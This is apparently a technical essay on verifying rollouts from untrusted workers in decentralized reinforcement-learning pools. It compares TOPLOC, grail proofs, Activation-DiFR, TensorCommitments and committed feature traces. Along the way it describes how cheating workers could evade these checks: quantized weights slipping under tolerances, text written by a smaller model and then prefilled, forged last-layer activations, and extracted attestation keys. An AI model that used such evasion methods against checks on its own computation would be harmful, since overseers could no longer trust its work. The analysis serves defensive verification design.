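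Paying four times as much may be acceptable for a few valuable evaluations, but for rollouts it would cancel much of what the organisers save by renting strangers' machines.

Agreement between two workers is also weaker evidence than it looks in an open pool, because one owner can register many workers. If an owner controls 20% of the pool and the organisers assign jobs at random, both copies of a job go to that owner 4% of the time. Separate owners can also return matching answers from the wrong checkpoint without coordinating. If both skip the latest download and run the previous checkpoint with the assigned seed, their answers will match exactly, and the job will never reach the referee.

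### Chips that sign for their software

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor. Programs inside it use memory that the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system, can't read or change. Remote attestation lets someone on another machine check which program is running inside. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The validator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

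This would be very convenient for rollouts. The approved program could check the checkpoint's hash, fetch the assigned prompt, sample the tokens and score the answer, so one signed report could cover most of what a worker might falsify. The validator wouldn't repeat any of the work, so it would have no numbers to compare and rounding differences wouldn't matter.

Many machines in an open pool can't provide attestation, though. NVIDIA offers it on data-centre GPUs from the H100 generation onwards, together with a protected virtual machine on the server's Intel or AMD processor, but its gaming cards don't support it. A run that required attestation would exclude the machines with four RTX 3090s that Prime Intellect invited to join INTELLECT-2.

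A worker's owner is also the hardest person to defend against. Cloud companies sell chip-based protection mainly to customers who worry about a dishonest administrator or a hacked server, and those attackers usually can't take the hardware apart. The owner can open the case, attach equipment to the circuit board and spend weeks on it without anyone noticing. Chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will resist such physical attacks.

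In 2025, academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to watch the traffic between its processor and memory and recover the keys that sign attestation reports. An owner with such a key could sign a report for the approved software while running something else, until the manufacturer revoked the key. This also undermines GPU attestation, because the GPU depends on the protected virtual machine beside it. One recovered key could cover every rollout the owner submits, which makes the attack more worthwhile in a rollout pool than in most places. The organisers must also trust the manufacturer, which could sign false reports itself.

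Some designs try to get around the shortage of suitable GPUs by protecting only a small part of the work. A trusted environment on the CPU sends the heavy matrix multiplications to an unprotected GPU and hides a few test inputs among the real ones. It has the correct test results in advance, so a GPU that returns false results should eventually fail a test.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows how to defeat two systems of this type. To save time, these systems build every test by mixing the same small set of prepared inputs, ten in the paper's example. The tests therefore share a pattern, and an attacker who observes enough of them can learn to recognise it. The GPU can then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

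The same shortcut also broke systems that hide a model's weights. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets protecting one layer of an 8-billion-weight model in about six minutes. This attack matters less for rollouts because the workers usually receive the weights anyway.

Both attacks work even if the trusted hardware is perfect. Fresh random tests would prevent them, but the trusted environment would have to calculate the right answers itself, and avoiding that calculation was the reason for using the GPU.

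### Accepting a near match

The remaining option is to recompute the rollout on whatever hardware the validator has and accept small differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, expect such statistical checks to stay necessary wherever several kinds of GPU and software are acceptable. Their results suggest that differences between honest runs are small enough for these checks to work. When the validator uses the worker's text and sampling seed, it picks the same token as the worker more than 98% of the time. The validator chooses each token based on the worker's preceding text, so one early disagreement doesn't affect later comparisons, as it would if the validator generated its own copy.

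The size of a difference also helps identify its cause. Cankaya found that changing the number format of the weights shifted the results most, followed by changing the attention software and then the type of GPU. Using prefill instead of decode, or a different batch size, mattered less. A worker that secretly rounds its weights to save memory should therefore look different from one that uses another type of GPU. But Cankaya objects to approximate matching because a cheater can exploit the tolerance. A validator that allows for different GPUs will also accept any shortcut that changes the numbers by less than a change of GPU would.

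## How does TOPLOC show which model processed a text?

TOPLOC uses a model's hidden states to check whether that model processed a text. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest numbers from the policy's last layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. The validator then runs its own copy of the policy over the finished text and checks whether its numbers are close to the worker's. In the original tests, the method made no errors in distinguishing honest runs from runs with another model or prompt, and it slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1%. It doesn't show that the model chose the tokens, and its fixed thresholds miss some shortcuts, including 8-bit arithmetic.

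### What the worker computes

Every layer of the model contributes to the last hidden state, so a worker that rounds the weights, skips a layer or loads another model changes that state. Editing the answer afterwards also causes a mismatch, because the validator's hidden states change from the edited token onwards.

TOPLOC is a locality-sensitive hash of the model's hidden states, a short summary from which a validator can tell whether two sets of hidden states were close. An ordinary checksum would not work because hidden states computed on honest machines often differ in their last bits.

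Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the original tests, computes 4,096 numbers per token in its last layer. At two bytes each, the numbers for 32 tokens take up 262 KB. Ong and colleagues reduce this about a thousandfold in five steps.

1. The worker puts the hidden states of 32 tokens end to end in one list and numbers the positions, here from 0 to 131,071.
2. It picks the 128 largest values and notes where they are.
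3. It divides each position by a whole number, the modulus, and keeps only the remainder. The modulus has to give 128 different remainders, so the worker searches downwards from 65,536 until it finds one that does.
4. It finds the polynomial with 128 coefficients that passes through all 128 points, each made of a remainder and a value. All the arithmetic wraps around at the modulus.
5. It sends the modulus and the coefficients. Each takes two bytes, which makes 2 + 256 = 258 bytes.

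In step 4, the worker reads the 16 bits of each value as a whole number. For example, 13.5 becomes 16,728 and 13.375 becomes 16,726.

The polynomial saves space because the worker never sends the positions, which the validator can find itself if it has the right model. Each position in a list of 131,072 needs 17 bits, so sending the 128 positions and their values directly would take 528 bytes.

### A toy case with three values

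Suppose a tiny model computes eight numbers per token and the worker makes a fingerprint every two tokens. Each fingerprint then covers 16 numbers, at positions 0 to 15. Suppose the three largest values are 7 at position 2, 3 at position 5, and 9 at position 15.

The worker tries 13 as the modulus, but position 15 then leaves a remainder of 2, the same as position 2, and a polynomial can't have two different values at the same point. With 11, the remainders are 2, 5 and 4, so the polynomial has to pass through (2, 7), (5, 3) and (4, 9).

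A polynomial c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² has three unknown coefficients, and three points fix them. Subtracting the equations from one another leaves 5c₂ = 3. In ordinary arithmetic c₂ would be 0.6. In arithmetic that wraps around at 11 it is 5, because 5 × 5 = 25, and 25 leaves a remainder of 3. The other coefficients follow, and the polynomial is

1 + 4x + 5x²

At x = 4 it gives 1 + 16 + 80 = 97, which leaves the required remainder of 9. The worker sends 11, 1, 4 and 5.

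The modulus has to be prime because of the division in the middle of the calculation. With a modulus of 10, no whole number solves 5c₂ = 3, since multiples of 5 only leave a remainder of 0 or 5. In the worked example for Ong and colleagues' software library, every fingerprint starts with 65,497, a prime just below the largest number that fits in two bytes. All ordinary 16-bit values correspond to whole numbers below 65,408, so reducing them modulo 65,497 doesn't change them.

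If rounding on another GPU had turned the 9 into an 8, the coefficients would have been 6, 6 and 0 instead of 1, 4 and 5. Because a tiny change in one value can change every coefficient, the validator would learn nothing from comparing two fingerprints directly and has to evaluate the worker's polynomial instead.

### How the validator checks it

The validator runs prefill over the prompt and the submitted answer, finds the 128 largest values in each block of 32 tokens, and evaluates the worker's polynomial at their positions. The polynomial gives the worker's exact value at positions that were also in the worker's list, and a more or less arbitrary number at the others.

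In the toy case, an honest validator might find 7, 3 and 8 at positions 2, 5 and 15. The polynomial gives 7, 3 and 9 there, which is a near match. With a different model, the validator's largest values might be at positions 1, 6 and 11. The polynomial gives 10, 7 and 1 there, which are unrelated to the values the validator computed.

TOPLOC compares each pair of values by exponent and by mantissa. In the 16-bit format INTELLECT-2 used, the exponent gives the range a number falls in, and the mantissa gives its position within that range. For example, the exponent of 13.5 places it between 8 and 16. The mantissa divides that range into 128 steps, and 13.5 is at step 88. The value 13.375 has the same exponent and is at step 86, so the two differ by two steps.

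The validator counts the exponents that differ. Where the exponents match, it computes the mean and median absolute difference between the mantissas. A block fails if any of these three values is above its threshold.

| Largest result allowed in a block | 16-bit check | 32-bit check |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents that disagree | 38 | 8 |
| Mean mantissa difference | 10 | 256 |
| Median mantissa difference | 8 | 128 |

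Mantissa steps are far smaller in the 32-bit check than in the 16-bit check, so the 32-bit thresholds are stricter than they look. In the 16-bit check, ten steps are a difference of 4% to 8%, depending on where in the range the value lies, which is a generous tolerance. When the library's example multiplies every hidden state by 1.01, all the exponents still agree and the mean mantissa difference is between one and two steps. By the same reasoning, a shortcut that changed the large values by 3% would probably pass.

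Exponents can disagree in honest runs too. The values 15.9375 and 16 are neighbours in the 16-bit format and differ by 0.4%, but their exponents differ because one is in the range from 8 to 16 and the other is in the range from 16 to 32. A small rounding difference can also push a value near the bottom of the top 128 off the list and bring in another. The check therefore has to allow a good number of mismatches.

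### Why the largest values

A hidden state is the sum of many positive and negative terms, and the result of each addition is rounded. The rounding error depends on the size of the terms, so if they are around 100, an error of 0.4 is quite possible whatever the total is. That error is less than 1% of a total of 50, but if large terms cancel out and leave a total of 0.5, it can change the total to 0.9 or 0.1.

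The effect on exponents is even stronger. Values from 32 up to 64 share an exponent, so an error of 0.4 changes it only if the value is very close to 32 or 64. Near zero, each exponent covers a tiny range, so the same error can move a value across several of them. Ong and colleagues therefore keep the large values, which vary least between honest machines, and leave out the small ones, where a mismatch would be weak evidence of cheating.

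This choice also makes some shortcuts harder to detect. A shortcut that mainly changes the small values, or changes all values slightly, affects the fingerprint less than it affects the hidden state as a whole.

### Honest runs and cheats in the original tests

Ong and colleagues first measured how much honest runs differ. They generated answers on one setup and checked them on another, varying the GPU type and the attention kernel. In the worst block, 28 of the 128 exponents did not match.

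TOPLOC then tested a worker that generated its answer with an altered prompt while the validator checked it with the original. The hidden states of the answer depend on all the text before it, so the fingerprints should differ, and at least 67 exponents disagreed in every case. The threshold of 38 is ten above the most disagreements in any honest run and 29 below the fewest with an altered prompt.

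In the closest altered-prompt case, 67 of the 128 exponents mismatched and 61 agreed. An unrelated polynomial gives the right exponent about once in 256 tries, so on average fewer than one of the 128 would agree. The same model evidently computes many of the same large values whichever prompt comes first. This makes an altered prompt harder to catch than an unrelated model, and it suggests that small changes to the model itself will be harder still to catch.

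In the model-swap tests, the worker ran one model while the validator checked with another, and the check detected every swap. A worker that replaces a 32-billion-weight policy with a much smaller model to save compute, and sends the small model's hidden states, has practically no chance of passing. The two models' hidden states usually have different numbers of values per token, so the positions don't correspond.

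In the precision tests, TOPLOC caught 16-bit computation that a worker had claimed was 32-bit. However, 32-bit computation passed the 16-bit check, because rounding a more exact result gives nearly the same 16-bit numbers. This hardly matters for rollouts, since a worker that uses 32 bits when the organisers asked for 16 has only used more computing power than it needed to.

Ong and colleagues summarize these results as 100% accuracy, with no false alarms and no missed cheats. That holds for the cheats and setups they tested, but the threshold has to be far more reliable in a training run. At 6,000 tokens per rollout, a single INTELLECT-2 step contains about 770,000 blocks. If one failed block is enough to reject a rollout, and honest blocks fail only once in a million, the validators will still reject at least one honest rollout in about half of all steps. A margin of ten exponents may be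 enough to prevent this, but tests on a few thousand answers couldn't have shown whether it is.

### What it costs

The fingerprint takes about 8 bytes per token, regardless of model size. That is about 49 KB for a 6,000-token rollout and about 200 MB for the 4,096 rollouts in a step. Sending complete hidden states would take about 200 GB per step, even for a model with vectors as short as Llama-3.1-8B's. Ong and colleagues measured 0.26 milliseconds to make the fingerprint and 81 milliseconds to check it, whereas a cryptographic proof takes many minutes for one pass through a model.

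In INTELLECT-2, the worker's software copied the hidden states just before it sampled each token. It made a fingerprint every 32 tokens and could then discard those hidden states, so it didn't have to store them for a whole answer. The CPU computed the fingerprints while the GPU kept generating. Jaghouar and colleagues measured a drop of about 1% in tokens per second.

The prefill pass accounts for nearly all of the validator's cost. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill is usually three to five times cheaper than generating the text, far below the upper limit that Jaghouar and colleagues give. In the largest run for which Prime Intellect has given a figure, checking was 25 times cheaper. At that ratio, checking every rollout adds 4% to the organisers' inference costs, compared with 25% if checking is only four times cheaper.

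### Models split across machines

The 25-fold figure comes from SYNTHETIC-2, a run in the summer of 2025 in which strangers' computers generated four million answers to reasoning tasks. The organisers wanted many of the answers to come from DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has hundreds of billions of weights and is too large for a single GPU and for most contributors' machines. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), describes how groups of workers shared the model. Each worker computed one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and sent the hidden states to the next worker. The last worker chose the token and sent it back to the first to begin the next cycle.

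With the original TOPLOC, a wrong fingerprint from the last layer could be the fault of any worker in the group, so slashing all of them would punish honest owners for someone else's mistake.

In version 2 of TOPLOC, the validator first checks the last hidden state, which depends on every stage. If it passes, the validator accepts the whole group's work. If it fails, the validator replays the stages in order and compares each stage's output with that stage's fingerprint. The first mismatch identifies the faulty worker, and only that worker loses its reward. Later stages will normally fail to match too, but only because they received wrong numbers. The validator replays stages only after a failure, so checking an honest run takes hardly any more computation.

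Version 2 also added a sampling check that uses random numbers the validator can reproduce. Prime Intellect acknowledged that the original method couldn't detect a worker that fed arbitrary text through the model.

The mix of hardware tested the tolerance harder than any laboratory experiment did. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 736 of the 1,253 GPUs were data-centre H100s and H200s in machines of eight, and the rest included many 3090 and 4090 gaming cards. Prime Intellect's 25-fold figure is the median speed advantage of checking over generation, averaged over all the models in the run. It may slightly overstate the method's advantage, because passing every token around a ring of distant machines slows generation, and a validator doesn't have to do that.

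### Were all 37 slashings false alarms?

The check led to 37 slashings during the run. Prime Intellect divided this by four million samples and reported a false positive rate of 0.000925%, about one in 108,000. Calling this a false positive rate implies that all 37 workers were honest.

That is possible, but it would mean that more than a thousand GPUs from a pool with no application process, and with rewards at stake, produced no detectable cheating. Prime Intellect gives no breakdown of the 37 cases and doesn't explain how it could tell false alarms from correctly caught cheating. The simplest explanation is that it counted every slashing as an error to state the worst case. If so, the true rate of false alarms is lower than the published one.

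The rate could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that validators checked all four million samples. If they checked only one in ten, 37 failures would mean a rate of about one in 10,800.

Even at the published rate, a training run with INTELLECT-2's batches of 4,096 rollouts would wrongly reject only one rollout every 26 steps, which wouldn't noticeably affect the policy. But the rejected worker's owner may lose a deposit, so a run that slashes deposits after a single failure needs some way to appeal.

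The figure does not measure how many cheats passed. A loose threshold produces few false alarms almost by definition, and the run could have had the same 37 slashings whether the other workers were honest or used a shortcut that the threshold allows. To measure missed cheats, the organisers would have to plant some, for example by running a few workers with 8-bit weights and counting how many the validators caught.

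### One threshold for every model

TOPLOC's best-documented weakness is that it can't reliably detect 8-bit inference. Ong and colleagues list this among the method's limits, because the hidden states of an 8-bit run are too close to those of a 16-bit run for the thresholds to separate them reliably. A few months later, Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models (models with rounded weights). Both statements can be true only if "quantized" means coarser than 8 bits.

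Karvonen and colleagues attribute the problem to TOPLOC's use of one global threshold for all models, which they found failed to detect small deviations such as quantization. They kept TOPLOC's largest values but replaced the fixed thresholds with a simple classifier, trained for each model on examples of honest and dishonest runs. The classifier recognised 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a small number of tokens, which shows that the fingerprint itself contains enough information to detect them.

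A subtler cheat ran the model at full precision but stored its record of earlier tokens, the KV cache, in 8 bits. This saves memory and changes the hidden states only slightly. The table shows how many bytes per token the fingerprint needed to detect this cheat within a 32-token window. A score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing, and the scores count only settings at which fewer than 1% of honest runs raise an alarm.

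| Detection score | Llama-3.1-8B, both on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, worker on A100, validator on H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 54 |

When the worker and the validator have matching GPUs, less than a byte per token is enough, a tenth of TOPLOC's usual 8 bytes. If their GPUs differ, as they usually do in an open pool, the same fingerprint on the same model needs 32 bytes per token for a score of 0.999, and 8 bytes would give only about 0.95. More bytes are needed because the differences between GPUs when nobody cheats are about as large as the effect of the cheat.

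These results suggest two improvements that need no new fingerprint. The organisers can calibrate the thresholds for their own policy by collecting honest runs on the kinds of GPU they expect. They can also combine evidence across blocks, since the library returns a separate result for each one and a 6,000-token rollout has 188. A shift too small to fail any single block may still be obvious in the average over the whole rollout, or over everything one worker has submitted. Using a stricter threshold on single blocks would reject more honest workers with unusual hardware.

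Fanucci and El Hassani's short run suggested that an undetected 8-bit worker may do the policy little harm. Honest workers bear most of the loss, because they earn the same for work that costs more to do.

### Passing without the agreed computation

A worker can still get a genuine fingerprint for a small model's text by running the required model over it, so a validator also has to check the choice of tokens. This saves the worker time because prefill is faster than decode, as it is for the validator, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that the worker must still do the same forward pass it wanted to avoid.

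Ong and colleagues also warn that someone could imitate the last layer. A model that takes less compute, or the policy with some layers removed, might learn to produce roughly the same large values. It would have to match at least 90 of the 128 exponents in a block and come within a few percent on most of the values. This is hard, though the tolerance for honest GPUs makes it easier. In reinforcement learning, the policy also changes with each checkpoint, so a forger would have to keep retraining the imitation unless the policy changed so slowly that an old imitation still passed.

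The TOPLOC paper also warns that a customer could avoid paying by searching for prompts on which honest machines disagree unusually often, so that honest work fails the check. INTELLECT-2's organisers had little to gain from rejecting good rollouts, but they chose both the prompts and the thresholds, so machine owners also had to trust them not to reject honest work.

The last limit listed in the TOPLOC paper bears most directly on training. TOPLOC can't distinguish a lightly fine-tuned model from the original, because the weights change so little that the hidden states stay within the tolerance. A reinforcement-learning step is a very light fine-tune, so a worker that skips a download and keeps using the previous checkpoint may well pass.

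## Can the fingerprint be smaller, stricter or harder to forge?

Some newer fingerprints are smaller than TOPLOC's, some are stricter and some are harder to forge, but none is all three. The grail network's proof takes half as many bytes per token as TOPLOC's. A random projection of the hidden state can detect 4-bit weights from two to four tokens. In two schemes from 2026, the worker commits to its numbers before the validator checks a random few of them, so the validator doesn't have to run the policy. All of these designs still accept text that another model wrote if the worker runs the policy over it afterwards.

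### The grail proof

Templar Research built the grail proof for its own network of paid workers. Like TOPLOC, the proof uses the largest numbers in a hidden state, but it makes a separate fingerprint for each token.

1. The worker picks the 32 numbers furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.
2. It replaces each number with a bucket number from −15 to 15. The buckets follow a logarithmic scale, so they are wide for large values, and a small rounding difference rarely moves a value into another bucket.
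3. It multiplies each bucket number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127 and adds up the 32 products. The worker and the validator derive the same coefficients from shared randomness.
4. It sends the sum, which takes 4 bytes.

The validator picks 16 positions in the rollout, computes the sums itself and accepts small differences. The tolerance is 50 for early tokens and grows with position, because numerical drift builds up over a long text.

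Suppose there were only three values, with bucket numbers 9, −7 and 6 and coefficients 40, −85 and 12. The sum is 360 + 595 + 72 = 1,027. If the validator's GPU puts the last value in bucket 7, its sum is 1,039, which is within the tolerance. If it puts the middle value in bucket −8 instead, its sum is 1,112, which is outside the tolerance, and an honest worker fails the check.

About 60% of the possible coefficients are larger than 50 in absolute value, so a single value crossing a bucket boundary is often enough to fail an early position. TOPLOC tolerates 38 mismatched exponents out of 128. Grail bans a worker for about two hours after one failed proof. Templar Research justifies this by saying that false positives are essentially nonexistent, but it gives no count of honest rollouts to support the claim. A check this sensitive to bucket boundaries needs such a count for every pair of GPU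 types in the pool.

The smaller size matters little for rollouts. The fingerprint for a 6,000-token answer shrinks from 49 KB to 24 KB, but an INTELLECT-2 worker had to download a 62 GB checkpoint before it could start.

### What the 148 bits measure

Templar Research estimates that forging a grail proof is as hard as guessing a 148-bit key, which exceeds the 128 bits cryptographers usually aim for. The sums range from −60,960 to 60,960 (32 × 15 × 127), so there are 121,921 possible values. With a tolerance of 100 in each direction, 201 of them pass, so a guess has a 0.16% chance. The probability of guessing right at all 16 positions is then about 1 in 2^148.

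This calculation assumes that all 121,921 sums are equally likely, but they aren't. A sum of 60,960 requires every value to be in an outermost bucket and every coefficient to be at its limit with the matching sign. Normally, positive and negative products largely cancel, so the sum is much closer to zero. A forger who always sends zero therefore does better than one who picks a sum at random.

For a more realistic estimate, suppose all 32 bucket numbers are 10 or −10, and the coefficients are independent and spread evenly over their range. Each coefficient then has a standard deviation of 73.6, each product 736, and the sum 736 × √32, or about 4,160. On a bell curve with that standard deviation, 1.9% of sums fall within 100 of zero, about twelve times the published chance. Over 16 positions, that gives 91 bits. The figure would be 75 bits if the bucket numbers were all 5, and 100 bits if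 they were all 15, which is the best case for the proof.

Even these figures assume that the forger knows nothing about the policy and that the 16 positions are independent. In the closest case from Ong and colleagues' altered-prompt tests, almost half of the large values still had the right exponent, so a forger could learn which values are usually large. If the forger could predict half of the terms in each sum, 91 bits would fall to 83.

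No one will get through 75 bits by luck, so the corrected figures don't make the proof unsafe. But a worker on grail doesn't have to guess. It needs the policy's weights to do its job, and with them, one prefill pass over any text gives it the correct sums. Security against such a worker depends on how much compute that pass takes and whether a calculation that takes less could stay within the tolerance, and the 148-bit figure measures neither of these.

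### Projecting the whole hidden state

Activation-DiFR (Karvonen et al., November 2025) compresses the hidden state with a random projection instead of selecting its largest values. The worker and the validator use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, for example one with 8 rows of 4,096 numbers. The worker multiplies its hidden state by this matrix and sends the 8 results, at one byte each. The validator multiplies its own hidden state by the matrix and measures the distance between the two lists. Random projections approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so hidden states that are far apart usually give lists that are far apart.

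Each of the 8 results mixes all 4,096 values, so a small change spread over the whole hidden state affects the fingerprint, whereas TOPLOC would miss much of it. Small values don't cause problems here as they do in TOPLOC's exponent check, because an error of 0.4 adds the same amount to the distance whether the value is 0.5 or 50.

The projection takes about 33,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion to run an 8-billion-weight model. The validator still needs a full prefill pass, and it must first calibrate the test on honest runs.

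The table gives the detection scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models tested. It uses the same scale (0.5 means guessing) and 1% limit on false alarms as the earlier table for TOPLOC.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Wrong sampling seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
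| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The paper's headline result is a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights from two tokens. That score doesn't include the 1% limit on false alarms, and with the limit, detection takes four tokens.

The wrong-seed column is a control. In that test, the worker ran the correct model but drew its tokens with the wrong random numbers, so its hidden states were correct and the fingerprint had nothing to detect. Without the 1% limit, the score was still about 0.85, probably because the classifier partly learned to recognise the GPU, since all the cheating runs used one type and the honest runs used several. Scores without the limit therefore make the fingerprint look better than it is.

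Karvonen and colleagues report that Activation-DiFR needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. When the worker and validator both used H200 chips, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache with a score of 0.999, half as much as TOPLOC. When the worker used an A100 and the validator an H200, it needed 7.25 bytes and TOPLOC needed 32. The projection is the better fingerprint, but the mismatched GPUs raised the data it needed 26-fold. In an open pool, a better model of the differences between honest GPUs may help more than a better fingerprint.

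The short list could also make forgery easier. If the seed never changed, a forger would have to imitate only 8 numbers per token instead of 4,096, and might train a small model to predict them. The organisers can prevent this by changing the seed for every batch.

### Cheating in the earlier layers

A fingerprint of the last layer can miss changes to earlier layers. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents attacks designed to exploit this.

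One attack adds noise to the weights of an earlier layer, keeping it small enough that the same entries stay on TOPLOC's list of the largest values. For example, if the smallest value on the list is 6 and the largest value off it is 4, the same entries stay on the list as long as no value moves by more than 0.9. Over a long answer, such small changes can still add up to different text.

Another attack edits the text, for example by swapping a name or reversing a negation. The attacker searches for edits that change the meaning but barely move the largest values, then overwrites those values with ones saved from a clean run. TensorCommitments improved median detection over TOPLOC by 12% for the noise and 48% for the edited text.

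The text attack is less of a threat to a training run than one might expect from the 48%. The attacker needs a clean run of the correct model, so the attack saves no computation, and a saboteur can get a genuine fingerprint more easily by running the policy over the edited text. Shortcuts that save computation are more relevant. Baser and colleagues tested three, applying each to only some of the model's blocks (groups of layers).

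| Shortcut in some of the blocks | TOPLOC detected | TensorCommitments detected |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing weight matrices with smaller approximations | 73% | 92% |
| Skipping blocks | 97% | 99% |
| Computing in 4 bits and reporting 16 | 62% | 90% |

TOPLOC does worst on the shortcuts that approximate a block, which fits with its known difficulty with rounded weights.

### How TensorCommitments checks a block

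After every block, the worker saves the hidden states and computes a commitment to them. A commitment is a short value that fixes a set of numbers, so that the worker can later prove what any one of them was but can't change it. The worker combines these commitments in a tree and sends the root, a 48-byte value, with its answer.

The validator then chooses some blocks and a few numbers within them. For each number, the worker reveals the committed inputs, and the validator recomputes it from those inputs and its own copy of the weights. The result must match the committed number within a tolerance. Because the validator starts from the worker's inputs to that block, rounding differences from earlier blocks don't build up. This should allow a tighter tolerance than a comparison at the end of the model.

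For a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens, the worker needed 98.6 milliseconds after an inference run of about 10 seconds, an overhead of 0.97%. The validator needed 12 milliseconds and no GPU. The commitments and proofs totaled 880 bytes, or about 2 bytes per token.

These figures leave out some of the data that the worker must send and store. The 880 bytes don't include the inputs that the worker reveals during the check, which for attention include the states of all earlier tokens. The worker must also keep every block's hidden states until the check ends. At 16 bits, that is at least 0.4 MB per token for this model, or 2.5 GB for a 6,000-token rollout, and a worker usually writes many rollouts at once. TOPLOC's worker can discard its hidden states every 32 tokens.

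The commitments also rely on secret numbers that someone generates once and must then destroy, since anyone who kept them could forge proofs. In a run like INTELLECT-2, the trainer could do this, because the run already depends on the trainer. Verifying without a GPU helps less here than it would for an ordinary customer, because a validator that also checks the choice of tokens has to run the policy anyway.

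The validator's choice of blocks affects which cheats it can catch. Baser and colleagues rank blocks by how strongly a disturbance in them is likely to change the answer. If the validator always checks the top-ranked blocks, a worker who knows the rule can cheat in the others without being caught. In their test, every such cheat went unnoticed, though only 4% changed the answer. When the blocks were chosen at random, 20% of cheats went unnoticed, and 10.6% both went unnoticed and changed the answer.

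A customer who cares only about the answer might prefer the fixed choice. For paid rollouts, the random choice is safer, because a fixed one would let a worker take shortcuts in the same blocks every time and still collect full pay.

### Why the commitment has to come first

A validator that checks only a sample of rollouts has to collect every fingerprint before revealing which rollouts it will check. Suppose it checks one rollout in ten and requests only that rollout's fingerprint. A cheating worker can generate all ten with a small model, wait for the request, and then run the policy over that one rollout. If the worker has to send all ten fingerprints first, it has to run the policy over all ten.

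Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, measured the effect of making a model's host commit to internal data before the verifier asks questions. The comparison was with SVIP, an earlier method in which the host answers questions about the model's hidden states after delivering the text. Liu ran 11 attackers that served users from a substitute model and used the advertised model only to answer the verifier. All 11 passed when they only had to answer questions afterwards, but all 11 failed at the same thresholds when they first had to commit to the substitute's internal data.

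INTELLECT-2's workers met this condition because they uploaded fingerprints for the whole rollout before a validator looked at it. Grail needs more care because it uses randomness to choose both the coefficients and the 16 positions. The worker needs the coefficients to compute its sums, but it shouldn't learn the positions until it has sent a sum for every token.

### Committing to features

Liu's protocol fingerprints a layer in the middle of the model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that translates a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each token, the worker records the 32 most active features and their values. It hashes these records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one 32-byte hash is left, and publishes that hash with the text. The validator then asks for the records of a few random tokens and compares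 them with reference values from honest runs on 96 test prompts. The score is the average deviation, measured in units of normal hardware noise.

All 17 attackers in the main tests scored above the threshold, including models from other families and small models trained to imitate the real model's hidden states. An attacker who invents the features without running the model scores at least 29 times the threshold.

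The closest attempt came from a 0.6-billion-weight model imitating a 1.7-billion-weight one. Its score was 57.4 before the main training and 4.19 after 24 minutes of training on about 32 cents' worth of computing, still above the threshold of 1.51. Larger adapters and an attack aimed directly at the scoring rule did no better, and the margins were much wider on two other models. But since 32 cents' worth of training reduced the score by a factor of 14, the method needs tests against attackers with far larger budgets.

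False alarms are a bigger obstacle for rollouts. Liu set the threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs and estimates that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6%. At that rate, validators would reject about 108 honest rollouts in each INTELLECT-2 step of 4,096. The organisers would also need a sparse autoencoder for their policy, and new reference values as training changed the policy. The 17 attackers did not include the correct model with rounded weights.

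An attacker can also write the text with a small model and run the real model alongside it to produce genuine commitments. Liu found that this took 97% as long as honest service, but that result comes from a single software setup and probably doesn't hold for rollouts. If the policy can prefill text four times as fast as it can write it, and the small model writes ten times as fast as the policy, the attack takes 25% + 10% = 35% as long as honest service.

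### The designs side by side

The last column reports tests on different models against different cheats, so it doesn't rank the designs.

| Design | Data sent | Extra work for the worker | Work for the validator | What the tests detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes per token | About 1% | One prefill pass | Other models and altered prompts; 8-bit weights not reliably |
| Grail proof | 4 bytes per token | Small; no published figure | One prefill pass for each sampled rollout | Wrong models in live use; no published detection rates |
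| Activation-DiFR | About 0.4 bytes per token with matching GPUs, up to 30 with different ones | One small matrix multiplication per token | One prefill pass, plus calibration for each model | 4-bit weights from 2 to 4 tokens, 8-bit KV cache from about 16 |
| TensorCommitments | About 2 bytes per token, plus the inputs revealed in the check | 0.97%, plus storage for all hidden states | 12 milliseconds without a GPU | 90% to 99% of shortcuts in some of the blocks |
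| Committed feature traces | 224 bytes per answer with one token opened | At most 2.1% for 32 answers at once, 18.5% for one | Comparison with stored values | All 17 substitute models; rounded weights not tested |

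## How can a validator tell that the model chose the tokens?

A validator can check this most reliably by fixing the random numbers a worker samples with. It can then compute the token the policy should have produced at each position and compare it with the token the worker sent. Honest workers usually match on more than 98% of tokens. INTELLECT-2 and grail relied on looser checks that test only whether the tokens are reasonably probable under the policy. Those checks catch text from a much smaller model, but a worker can adjust its sampling to get past them, and a short planted phrase hardly changes their results.

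### Writing with one model and reading with another

A worker can generate text with a small model, then run the policy over it to get a genuine fingerprint. This takes about 35% as long as honest work at the speeds assumed earlier. Templar Research calls this the prefill–decode split. Singh (2025) describes *LOGIC*, Inference.net's verification method for its network of outside GPUs, and calls the trick a "speculative decoding attack". The name is confusing because speculative decoding is also an honest technique.

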